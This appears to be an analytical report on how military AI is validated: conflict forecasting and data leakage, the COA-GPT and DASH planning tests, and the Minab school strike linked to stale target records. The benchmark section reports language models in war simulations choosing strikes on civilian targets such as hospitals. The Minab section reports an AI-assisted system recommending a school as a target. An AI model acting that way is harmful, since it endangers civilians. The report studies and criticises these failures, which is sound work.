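| Kaufman and colleagues (accuracy) | 99.0% → 97.4% | 98.7% → 97.2% |

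Wang's method kept a lead of 0.01, but fell behind (0.77 against 0.80) when tested only on years after the training data. Kaufman's team had compared its models with a rule that always predicts peace. That rule was right 86.1% of the time because the paper counted every year of a continuing war. A rule that repeats last year's outcome was right 97.5% of the time, slightly more often than the corrected model.

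These corrections remove the evidence that machine learning was better, but they don't show that it is worse. Muchlinski's later test set has only 19 outbreaks, so by a standard approximation the margin of error around 0.64 is about ±0.14, much larger than the difference between 0.64 and 0.68. Kapoor and Narayanan also caution that a test set with 95% of its values missing is a poor basis for any score. Small test sets are common in this field. Another of the 12 papers, by Robert Blair and Nicholas Sambanis, reported an AUC of 0.85 from 11 outbreaks, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95. Nine of the 12 gave no margin of error or significance test when comparing models.

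### Eight kinds of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 scientific fields and sorted the errors into eight kinds. The examples here apply their categories to conflict forecasting.

| Kind of leakage | How it could arise in a forecast of war |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | The developer scores the model on its training years |
| Joint preparation | Software fills gaps in training and test data together |
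| Joint feature selection | The developer picks features that match all known wars, including the test ones |
| Duplicates | Two reports of one battle end up on either side of the split |
| Illegitimate features | The inputs include the length of a war that has yet to start |
| Temporal leakage | The model trains on later years than it is tested on |
| Dependent cases | Neighbouring districts in one war fall on either side of the split |
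| Unrepresentative test cases | The test leaves out borderline crises, which are the hardest to call |

The last kind is not leakage in the usual sense, since no information passes from the test cases to the model, but Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it inflates scores in the same way. It resembles the problem with the Dutch vehicle photographs, where close-ups from the web stood in for distant vehicles in the field. The list of affected research has kept growing, and one review on the paper's website found such errors in 156 of 171 legal studies.

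As a remedy, they propose a sheet of 21 questions on which developers justify how they split the data and why each feature would be available at the time of the forecast. But nobody can check the answers without the code and data. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg found the problems in the 2016 article only by comparing it with its code, which outsiders can't do with a classified model.

### Forecasts lodged in advance

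Forecasting events that haven't happened yet prevents most of this leakage, because nobody knows the outcomes. The best-known public effort is VIEWS, the Violence Early Warning System, which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) runs with Uppsala University. Its first competition asked researchers to predict changes in the number of deaths from armed conflict, by country and, within Africa, by small grid square. According to PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted*, a decade of progress had made it much easier to predict that war or peace would continue, but sophisticated models still failed to anticipate changes.

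*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that complex models were the best individual tools for predicting changes in deaths, but that most entries scored worse on common measures than a rule that always predicts no change. That rule is exactly right in the many places that stay peaceful, but it never warns of a new war, so its lower average error does not make it a better warning system.

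In the second competition, thirteen teams forecast probabilities instead of single numbers for deaths in each month from July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024. Randahl and Vegelius (2024) explain in *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* that the organisers stored the forecasts securely until the outcomes were known. The teams also made forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using data up to October of the previous year. These forecasts add cases, but the developers already knew the outcomes.

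About 87% of country-months have no deaths, and for grid squares roughly 55 kilometres wide the share is 99%. This makes scoring difficult. One of the measures, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), penalises the distance between the forecast and the outcome. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast and y is the actual number of deaths, then

$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|.$$

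Another, the ignorance score, is in its simplest form −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores. Suppose 99 of 100 similar country-months have no deaths and one has 120.

| Forecast for every month | Average CRPS | Ignorance score in the month of war |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of 120 deaths, otherwise none | 1.19 | 6.6 |
| 60% chance of 2 deaths, otherwise none | 1.90 | infinite |
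| Certainly no deaths | 1.20 | infinite |

The first two forecasts have the same average, 1.2 deaths, but only the first includes a risk of war. Although it gives exactly the right probability, it beats a forecast of "certainly no deaths" by just 1% on the CRPS. The difference between these two is much larger on the ignorance score. The choice of measure can therefore determine which forecast ranks higher. In tests on past years, one neural network beat the simple benchmarks on the CRPS but lost on the ignorance score to a benchmark built from past death counts.

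A public dashboard that PRIO launched in 2024 shows the entries' forecasts for the live year alongside those for earlier years. Hegre and colleagues warned that a single year gives limited data and that scores vary considerably over time, so they planned to give the live year and the earlier years about equal weight in the final evaluation.

VIEWS correctly forecast six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven of the ten in 2024, according to ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, in an article on the VIEWS forecast for 2026. Because the deadliest wars often last for years, a list that repeated the previous year's ten countries would be much harder to beat than a random ten from about 190, which would get 0.5 right on average. The article does not give a score for the repeated list.

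### Defence users and the invasion of Ukraine

VIEWS has a documented link to the armed forces in Germany. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *Participation at the VIEWS Prediction Challenge* describes two models from the university, which belongs to the German military. The German foreign ministry helped fund the challenge, and a member of its early-warning unit sat on the scoring committee. These links show official interest, but they do not show that commanders act on the forecasts.

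Operational systems are harder to assess. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) mentions reported tests by the consultancy Rhombus Power and by Silicon Valley contractors, who built a tool to predict Taliban attacks while working with US special forces, but gives no accuracy figures for either. Rhombus Power has also claimed that its AI predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Erskine and Miller's source on the company is a 2023 article that its chief executive, Anshu Roy, co-wrote with the retired general Stanley McChrystal.

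Even if the warning was clear and early, one success is weak evidence of skill. A skilled system might warn before 80% of invasions and in 5% of crises that end peacefully, while an alarmist one might warn in 80% of all crises. Both would have had an 80% chance of being right about Ukraine, so the success gives no reason to prefer either. Over ten peaceful crises, however, the alarmist system would raise eight false alarms on average and the skilled one 0.5. Russia also massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 but did not invade, so the system's prediction then would be better evidence of its skill than its prediction the following winter.

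Selection weakens the claim further. If 20 companies each had a 10% chance of predicting the invasion by luck, the chance that at least one did would be 88%, and the successful company would be the one to advertise its prediction. The US government was also publicly warning of an invasion, so a buyer would need to know what the software added to those warnings. A vendor could answer these doubts by registering dated probabilities for every crisis it covers, as the VIEWS teams did.

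### Forecasts as a warning aid

A modest forecast can still be useful if acting on it takes few resources. Among 160 countries with an annual outbreak rate of 1.6%, about 2.6 new wars would start each year. A model with an AUC of 0.80, close to the higher corrected scores, could be used to make a watch list of the 17 countries most at risk. If the risk scores follow bell curves of equal width for countries that go to war and countries that do not, the list would include about 1.2 of the countries where the new wars start. Only 7% of the listed countries would go to war, but that is more than four times the general rate.

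Suppose stocking emergency supplies in a country costs $1 million and saves $50 million if war breaks out. Supplying all 17 countries on the list would cost $17 million and save about $60 million on average. An analyst could also use the list to decide where to look first, at almost no cost. Hegre and colleagues consider it more realistic to use forecasts to soften the consequences of a war than to prevent the war. Humanitarian funders seem to agree. A UN fund gave $700,000 to a project on people in need, according to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026).

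The same 7% would not justify attacking first. Müller and colleagues point out that it is almost impossible to show afterwards that advice to attack first was wrong, because a pre-emptive strike prevents anyone from seeing what the other side would have done. The list would also not justify ignoring other countries, since more than half of the new wars would begin in countries that were not on it.

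## Battle plans from COA-GPT and the DASH experiments

Unlike forecasts of war, most battle plans can never be checked against events, because the commander carries out at most one of the several that staff officers propose. Developers of planning software therefore have very few plans with known outcomes to learn from or test against, so they use simulators and the opinions of experienced officers. The best-documented examples are COA-GPT, a US Army research project built on a language model, and DASH, a series of US Air Force experiments. In one DASH experiment, judges rated 97% of the best tool's plans as viable, compared with 48% of the plans people made.

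### Plans with no known outcome

A planning aid starts with the material a commander would give a staff, such as the mission, a map and a list of friendly and enemy units. It must then assign each unit a task, a place and usually a time. Most designs generate several candidate plans and compare them. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes comparing them in an AI wargame that would estimate each plan's chance of success and likely damage, then recommend one. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) describes a system that searches for better starting positions by simulating the fight, but leaves open how to evaluate the simulated results.

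Military history offers few examples. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) mentions a database of 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991. Ten yes/no conditions, such as whether the attacker achieved surprise or had to cross a river, have 1,024 possible combinations, so 752 battles cannot cover them all. Each battle also shows only how one plan did against one enemy. If the attacker lost, the record doesn't show whether a rejected plan would have done better.

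Expert ratings are quicker to collect, but the published samples are tiny. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), three Brazilian fighter pilots used a 1-to-5 scale to rate three language models' answers to five questions. On the question about the advantages of flying in pairs, two models averaged 4.67 and the other 4.00. With three raters, an average of 4.67 is two fives and a four, so the gap is two rating points in total.

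*Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) tested a language model on ten questions about Brazilian air doctrine with known correct answers. The model, which had access to reference documents, answered eight correctly in 7.1 minutes. Three of four human analysts got all ten right and the fourth got eight, in 15 to 42 minutes. With only ten questions, the 95% interval for the system's true accuracy runs from about 44% to 97%. The test also covered only knowledge of doctrine, which is one part of making a good plan.

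### Few validated combat simulations

A simulator can produce thousands of outcomes, but they are useful only if its rules resemble combat. In *Military History and Validation of Combat Models*, the military historian Trevor Dupuy (2017) calls a model validated if its outputs are likely to represent what would happen in a real encounter between the same forces. An analyst could enter the forces and conditions of past battles, run the model and compare the results with history, but the shortage of battles limits this test too. If the designers adjusted the rules until the model reproduced those same battles, a good match is also weak evidence that it will predict the next one.

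Minguela-Castro and co-authors report that few tactical or operational combat models have been adequately validated. *Focusing the Issues and Challenges of Military Simulation Validation* cites Kleijnen's similar observation from 1995 that there were many papers on validating simulations but few case studies. Gallitelli quotes a 1988 US congressional publication on a well-known model of a war in Europe. The publication concluded that no such model can predict a real conflict, partly because leadership, morale and tactical competence are hard to measure.

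A simulator with inaccurate numbers can still help to compare plans. If it doubles everyone's losses, it may rank the plans correctly. But if it leaves out mud, it will overrate the plan that sends tanks across fields, and the ranking will be wrong. A planner therefore needs to know whether the simulator's errors affect all the candidate plans about equally, which is hard to know without validation.

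### COA-GPT crosses a river

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) of the Army Research Laboratory tested whether a general language model could plan an attack without extra training. They used two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, one that took only text as input and one that also took a satellite image marked with both sides' positions.

The instructions described the model as a commander's assistant and gave it two commands for moving and fighting. They also contained five sentences of doctrine, which mostly listed types of manoeuvre, attack and defence. The mission was to cross a river by several bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. The model received the coordinates of the four bridges and the type and position of every unit, 16 friendly and 17 hostile. It returned a named plan with a short rationale and one command for each friendly unit.

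A user could then ask for changes in ordinary language. To keep the comparison fair, Goecks and Waytowich gave every plan the same two comments. In the first, they asked for both friendly aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation unit. In the second, they asked for the scout to go to one bridge and for the remaining ground forces to split into two groups and advance on the enemy's two artillery units. The second comment contains much of a plan, so some of the improvement that followed came from the person who wrote it.

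The simulator was a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, in which altered game units represented Abrams tanks and mechanised infantry. The game's built-in AI controlled the enemy. It moved the enemy ground forces to fixed positions at the three main crossings, where they opened fire when friendly units came into range. The enemy aviation unit flew a fixed patrol.

A plan gained 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit that retreated over a bridge or was destroyed. Under these rules, a tank that crosses and is then destroyed without hitting anything scores zero, the same as a tank that never moves. The published rules award no points for seizing the objective, the mission's final goal.

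Goecks and Waytowich compared COA-GPT with a human expert and with agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from its score by trial and error. The strongest earlier agent had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. COA-GPT wrote its plans in seconds, and its text-only version beat all the earlier agents on average, even without human comments. With comments, the scores rose and varied less. The best version's average score was 3.4% below the expert's.

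COA-GPT did this even though it gave each unit only one command, at the start, while the expert and the other agents could give new orders throughout the battle. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this is one reason COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods.

Each version of COA-GPT has 50 results, but these come from five plans run ten times each in a mostly deterministic game, so ten runs of one plan are closer to one example than to ten. The human score comes from 15 attempts by one expert. With so few plans and one expert, a gap of 3.4% is little evidence of whether people or language models plan better. Goecks and Waytowich also write that COA-GPT adapts to new forces and terrain without retraining. This is true in the sense that a user can type in a new scenario, but they tested only one scenario and left others for future work.

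### How a plan becomes fitted to a simulator

A reinforcement-learning agent can overfit to a simulator by learning any quirk of the rules that earns points. COA-GPT's language model did not train on the game, so it did not overfit in that way. But its plans can still become fitted to the simulator if a user generates many and keeps the highest-scoring one.

Suppose one plan in 100 exploits a gap in the rules, for example by driving past defenders who never leave their positions, and the simulator scores such plans above all others. A set of three plans has about a 3% chance of including at least one of these, but a set of 300 has a 95% chance, so the commander would nearly always receive a plan that works only in the simulator.

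A large search does less harm when the simulator's errors are random. Suppose a plan's score is its real merit plus a simulator error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. In units of that spread, the highest-scoring of 10 plans will on average score 2.2 above the mean and have a real merit 1.1 above it. For 300 plans, those figures rise to 4.1 and 2.0. The larger search finds a better plan, though the score exaggerates how good it is. Whether generating hundreds of plans is worthwhile therefore depends on whether the simulator has loopholes, which a high score can't show.

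Gallitelli calls this danger "tactical overfitting", in which an algorithm generates plans that are perfect in simulation but do not transfer to the real world. The article compares COA-GPT's count of enemy losses with the body counts of the Vietnam War, which US units inflated to please their superiors. In a later survey, only 2% of American commanders considered those counts an effective measure of success. Gallitelli argues that a score based on losses may favour wearing the enemy down over manoeuvring around it. The article also criticises COA-GPT for leaving out morale, leadership and what Clausewitz called friction, the small mishaps that make everything in war harder than it looks on paper.

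Most of this is a fair description of the experiment. The model knew where every enemy unit was, and Goecks and Waytowich themselves call their simulated enemy simplistic and plan to build one that reacts. But Gallitelli wrongly describes the language models as already trained in military doctrine, when Goecks and Waytowich only put a few sentences of it in the instructions. The comparison with Vietnam is also a little inaccurate, because units in a simulation can't lie about their results. The article gives no example of a COA-GPT plan that failed outside the game, so tactical overfitting remains a plausible risk that nobody has measured. Researchers could measure part of it with little effort by running the same plans against an enemy that moves, or by removing a third of the enemy positions from the model's instructions, and seeing how far the scores fall.

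Gallitelli doesn't reject the tool or the use of numbers. A human staff usually has time to compare two or three plans, and Gallitelli considers it a real advantage that software can offer dozens.

### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested planning software against its own officers in a series of events, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each event, companies and a military software team build tools for one part of the planning process, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during operations, try them. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025) describes the first event, which ran for two weeks in Las Vegas in April 2025. A larger event in 2026, called MASH, linked several tools.

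| Event | Task | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Recommend what to do about a target | About seven times faster | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 10 plans in about 8 seconds; people made 3 in 16 minutes | On par with people, with some faulty plans |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Generate whole battle plans | Up to 90% faster | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |
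| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks, linked | Five or six tasks in the time of one, according to one user | No score published |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and generate plans | No figure published | No score published |

Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold increase in plans per minute from the DASH-2 figures. But Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the work, said the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a tool choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud and bad weather. He partly blamed the schedule, which gave developers two weeks to build their tools and too little time for all the checks.

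Faults like this reduce the time saved, because someone has to find them. People needed 16 minutes to write three plans. If an officer checks all ten of the machine's plans, the total time exceeds 16 minutes once each check takes more than about 95 seconds. Checking whether every sensor suits the weather could easily take longer. However, the officer would have ten plans to choose from rather than three, and could skip the obviously weaker ones.

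The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) is more favourable, reporting that the software was about as accurate as people. This doesn't contradict Claude, since people's plans have faults too. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The number of problems matters more than the number of solutions when judging reliability, because a tool that doesn't account for cloud cover will probably make the same mistake in most of its 300 solutions to a problem where cloud matters.

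According to the same release, one change to an algorithm "would have raised" the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. At 70%, a batch of 6,000 would contain 1,800 invalid recommendations, and at 90% it would contain 600. The wording suggests that the developers identified the change after seeing the results. If they calculated the 90% figure on the same 20 or so problems, it is only a training score.

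### Who judged the plans in DASH-3

In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force release, Henley reports that 97% of the best tool's plans in DASH-3 were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made. People typically took around 19 minutes, while the tools could produce a plan in under a minute. The organisers did not observe any hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output.

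Henley does not name the judges, list their criteria or give the number of plans. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports only that "the Air Force evaluated" the plans. It is not public whether the judges knew which plans came from software, or whether two judges would have agreed. "Viable" is a judgement that a plan could work, and nobody fought the battles, so the score does not show which plans would have won.

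Seven teams took part, and picking the best score favours lucky tools. But luck is unlikely to explain the 49-point gap between the best tool and people, so the software very probably did better on this task by these judges' standards.

The test conditions partly explain the gap. According to Breaking Defense, the organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems involving space, cyber and naval forces, and only an hour to solve them. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both people and software received about 20 pages of briefing, including spreadsheets on how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target. People often forgot or misremembered these figures, so the test partly measured memory.

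The winning company had also reformatted all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could read them. This is legitimate engineering, but in a war someone would have to repeat it whenever information arrived in a new form. The data were unclassified approximations, which made the problems even less familiar to people used to working with real performance figures.

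The DASH-3 simulation did not fully include weather, the source of Claude's example in DASH-2. Organisers introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97% is therefore weak evidence that developers have fixed that kind of fault. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. One participant described some of the output as "about 80% solutions", which made a good starting point for a human planner.

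### Linked tools in 2026

Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing an executable plan. Small error rates compound across steps. If each step were right 97% of the time, and errors were independent and went uncorrected, all 13 would be right only 67% of the time. An officer who checks the output between steps would raise that figure but slow the process.

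MASH, held in May 2026, joined three of these steps. Software recommended actions against a target, ranked the weapons or other means for each action, and then added supporting forces and timing. If each step were 90% reliable, the chain would be right 73% of the time on the same assumptions.

In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (2026), a captain recalls that one task had taken a team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they completed five or six. The Air Force used the participants as "expert evaluators", who looked for faults in the software and reported them to developers sitting behind them. The volume and quality of the plans rose markedly in the second week. Such feedback is a sensible way to improve a tool, but a poor way to measure it if the evaluators and problems stay the same, because the developers learn what those evaluators like to see.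 In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that the data analysis was still under way and that early trends resembled the previous successes in speed.

The most recent DASH took place in July 2026, according to Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (U.S. Air Force, 2026). Officials explain in the article that the unit's own veteran operators wrote the scenarios, which included real-time changes in the rules of engagement. Laboratory software compared runs with and without the new tools and showed companies the results of each trial immediately. Companies could use these results to tune their tools to the marking scheme. A final set of unseen scenarios, marked by people who had not worked with the developers, would guard against this.

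### What language models change

General language models need far less task-specific data than earlier planning agents. The reinforcement-learning agent in the COA-GPT comparison needed 112,000 battles to learn one scenario, while GPT-4 needed only written instructions because it had already been trained on an enormous amount of text. That text covers published doctrine and famous battles well, but includes little about classified operations, the current performance of weapons or an enemy's latest habits. Developers can supply missing facts in the instructions, as the DASH-3 organisers did with their spreadsheets, but it is harder to supply experience that nobody has written down.

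Pretraining also makes data leakage difficult to rule out. The Army Research Laboratory described COA-GPT's river-crossing scenario in a 2021 report, so GPT-4's training data may have included a description of it. Goecks and Waytowich do not discuss this possibility. Any leakage probably had little effect on the result, since a written description would not show which commands score well in the game. It could matter a great deal in tests on doctrine or past battles.

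The range of possible uses is a bigger problem for testers, as with the all-purpose "battle buddy" that Probasco and colleagues warned about. Ten kinds of mission, ten of terrain and ten of enemy make 1,000 situations. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate in one situation is below 5% takes about 60 error-free trials, so covering all of them would take about 60,000. A random sample of 300 trials would give a decent estimate of average reliability, but a commander needs to know how reliable the system is in the situation at hand, and at least 700 situations would go untested.

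### A benchmark of targeting choices

Some tests check only whether a model avoids certain bad choices, so they don't require knowing the best plan. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, counted how often language models chose to attack civilian targets in a simulated air conflict. The study tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 without added military training. It ran 30 simulations with each model, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

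In every simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each country could take three actions a turn from a list of 30, ranging from diplomacy to strikes. Five actions were strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Another five were strikes on "dual-use" targets, such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Attacks on dual-use targets are sometimes lawful.

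| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian targets struck per simulation | Dual-use targets struck per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

In a simulation, six countries with three actions each per turn could take 252 actions in total. Choosing at random would produce 42 strikes on civilian targets. All three models chose far fewer, and even for Llama 3.1 such strikes made up only about 1.4% of the available actions. But an adviser that even occasionally recommends bombing a hospital is a serious problem, especially if its user is in a hurry.

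Thirty simulations per model are enough to distinguish Llama 3.1 from Gemini 2.5, but not GPT-4o from Gemini 2.5. The region made no clear difference to the number of civilian targets struck. Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use target an expected number of civilian casualties, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. Each number is an average from just three historical attacks, so the numbers are better for comparing models than for predicting casualties. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test that stopped after four turns would have missed this rise, which is a reason to test models over many turns.

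Drinkall acknowledges that the list of actions may have encouraged violence, because half the actions were strikes. The study also has no human baseline, so nobody knows how often officers would have chosen the same targets in the same game. A model playing a country at war also has a different role from one drafting options for a commander who can reject them.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them with much more capable models. Military versions may also behave differently. Scale AI, for example, has adapted Meta's Llama 3 into Defense Llama, a secure model for strategic planning and generating courses of action. A force that wanted to use such a model would need to run the benchmark on that exact version and repeat it after each update.

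## The Minab school strike and out-of-date target records

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, and US databases still listed it as military. US forces chose their targets with the help of the Maven Smart System. Former officials say that the AI-supported systems mostly worked as designed, though the people using them may have been unable to keep up (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

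The reported cause of the strike was a wrong record in a database, so the strike is evidence about how an armed force maintains and verifies its data, not about overfitting.

### The site and the strike

The school had been visibly separate from the compound for about ten years. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that builders added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. In 2022 new walls cut off a neighbouring building that is now a medical clinic.

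An intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and flagged them in a digital tool, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

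The New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the entrances and the play area had appeared. Even the old images may have shown signs of a school, in which case their age can't fully explain the mistake. Correcting the record also required someone to look at the images again and change the building's classification.

The missiles struck between 10:30 and 11:30 a.m. Staff had just announced that the school was closing because of the war, and many parents had not yet arrived to collect their children. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). The mission also found that the second missile killed many children who had moved to the upper floor after the first. Amnesty International (2026) found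 that the attack hit 12 other structures in the adjacent compound, which fits the explanation that US planners treated the school as part of the base.

### Casualty figures

Early Iranian reports put the number of dead at 168, and Amnesty used that figure in March. In April the Minab prosecutor reduced it to 156: 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Early counts were difficult because rescuers could not at first identify about 40% of the bodies. In September the UN mission reported more than 150 dead, including around 120 schoolchildren. The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* attributes these numbers to Iranian officials, so they are not an independent count.

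The best-supported death toll comes from Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war. By October it had identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Airwars adds a name from a government list to its minimum only after finding an independent source for that person. An older passage in the same record still gives a minimum of 152.

### Maven's role and the pace of targeting

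According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's language model Claude was built into Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds.

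That pace leaves little time to check targets during the strikes. If an analyst needed half an hour to verify each target, checking 1,000 would take 500 hours, or 21 analysts working for a day without a break. But the school was a fixed site and had been recognisable for years, so analysts could have verified the record long before the war. At the same rate, verifying all 13,000 targets struck in the first month would take 6,500 hours, about a month's work for 40 people.

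Central Command, which ran the operation, reviewed its targets beforehand. It is unclear whether the command used target vetting, an optional process for checking the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip this step for strikes on the first day of a new campaign.

### What is established and what is disputed

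There is strong evidence that the US carried out the strike. Specialists identified the missile as a Tomahawk, and ProPublica notes that the US is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. An initial internal US inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible. As of June, the US had officially said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base.

The claim that the target record was out of date is nearly as well supported, since several news organisations reported it from their own official sources, but the documents are not public. CNN reported that investigators' findings reached Central Command in April, and that an official blamed the later delay on the need to examine failures going back years (carried by KEYT). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of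 Iran school strike*, 2026). The inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

How much the AI contributed is disputed. Officials familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the failures included outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems (Chennamkulath, 2026, *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. In March, however, the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

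These accounts are compatible, because Maven could have recommended the site and a person could have approved it. It is not known whether people checked less carefully because the recommendation came from software. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored these warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

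The UN mission reported that the US relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and failed to verify this adequately. This explanation is compatible with out-of-date target records if planners believed that the commander was in a building their database listed as military. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because the US had acted recklessly while aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. President Trump had said in June that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose, but the mission's finding of recklessness does not require that anyone knew the building was a school.

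### Why testing the model would not catch this

An input is stale if it was correct when recorded but no longer is. A model that ranks targets from a database can apply exactly the rule its developers intended and still recommend a school as a target, because its only information about the building is out of date.

Suppose a model makes errors on a share e of sites with correct records, a share q of all records is stale, and every stale record leads to a wrong answer. The total error rate is then

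$$(1-q)\,e + q.$$

If e is 1% and q is 3%, about 40 of 1,000 sites will have wrong answers, 10 because of the model and 30 because of stale records. Halving the model's error rate would prevent about five of these mistakes, while halving the number of stale records would prevent about 15.

An ordinary accuracy test could miss all 30. If testers take the right answers from the same database, a stale record supplies both the model's input and the label used to score its output, and the model would score 99%. Checking a Lavender marking against the intelligence that produced it has the same problem.

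Monitoring for distribution shift would not help much either. Software can sometimes flag unfamiliar images, such as the snow scenes on which Maven's detectors failed in Ukraine, but a stale record looks exactly as it did when it was correct. Even a well-calibrated model's confidence therefore doesn't fall.

Maven's roughly 60% accuracy at recognising objects, which Air Force Times linked to the strike, has little bearing on a mistake in a database. A better detector would have helped only if someone had run it on images of the school and compared the result with the database record.

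### Testing the records

Validation therefore has to cover the data supply as well as the model. One useful measurement is how quickly records go out of date. If a share r of military sites changes use each year, the share of records that are wrong after t years without an update is

$$1-(1-r)^t.$$

At a 1% annual rate of change, 7% of records would be wrong after seven years and 18% after 20. The Los Angeles Times found that target data used in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. The true rate of change is not public, but an armed force could estimate it by comparing 300 randomly chosen records with new images. If 15 were wrong, the error rate would be 5%, give or take 2.5 percentage points. A larger sample could show how the error rate varies with record age and site type, and commanders could use these results to set age limits for records.

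The age of the newest evidence in a target record matters more than the date of the last review. Analysts had reviewed the Minab building several times, so a "last reviewed" date might have looked reassuringly recent. A better record would give the date of the latest image, list who had examined it and link to it, so that the next analyst could see the evidence as well as the earlier conclusion.

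Links between systems are also easy to test. Testers could enter 100 clearly marked dummy notes in the tools that analysts use, then count how many reach the target database and how long they take. According to the Los Angeles Times, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database, so notes entered there would presumably not reach it unless someone copied them by hand. A force could also search its unconnected systems for notes about every site on its current target list. For Minab, that search might have found the 2019 note.

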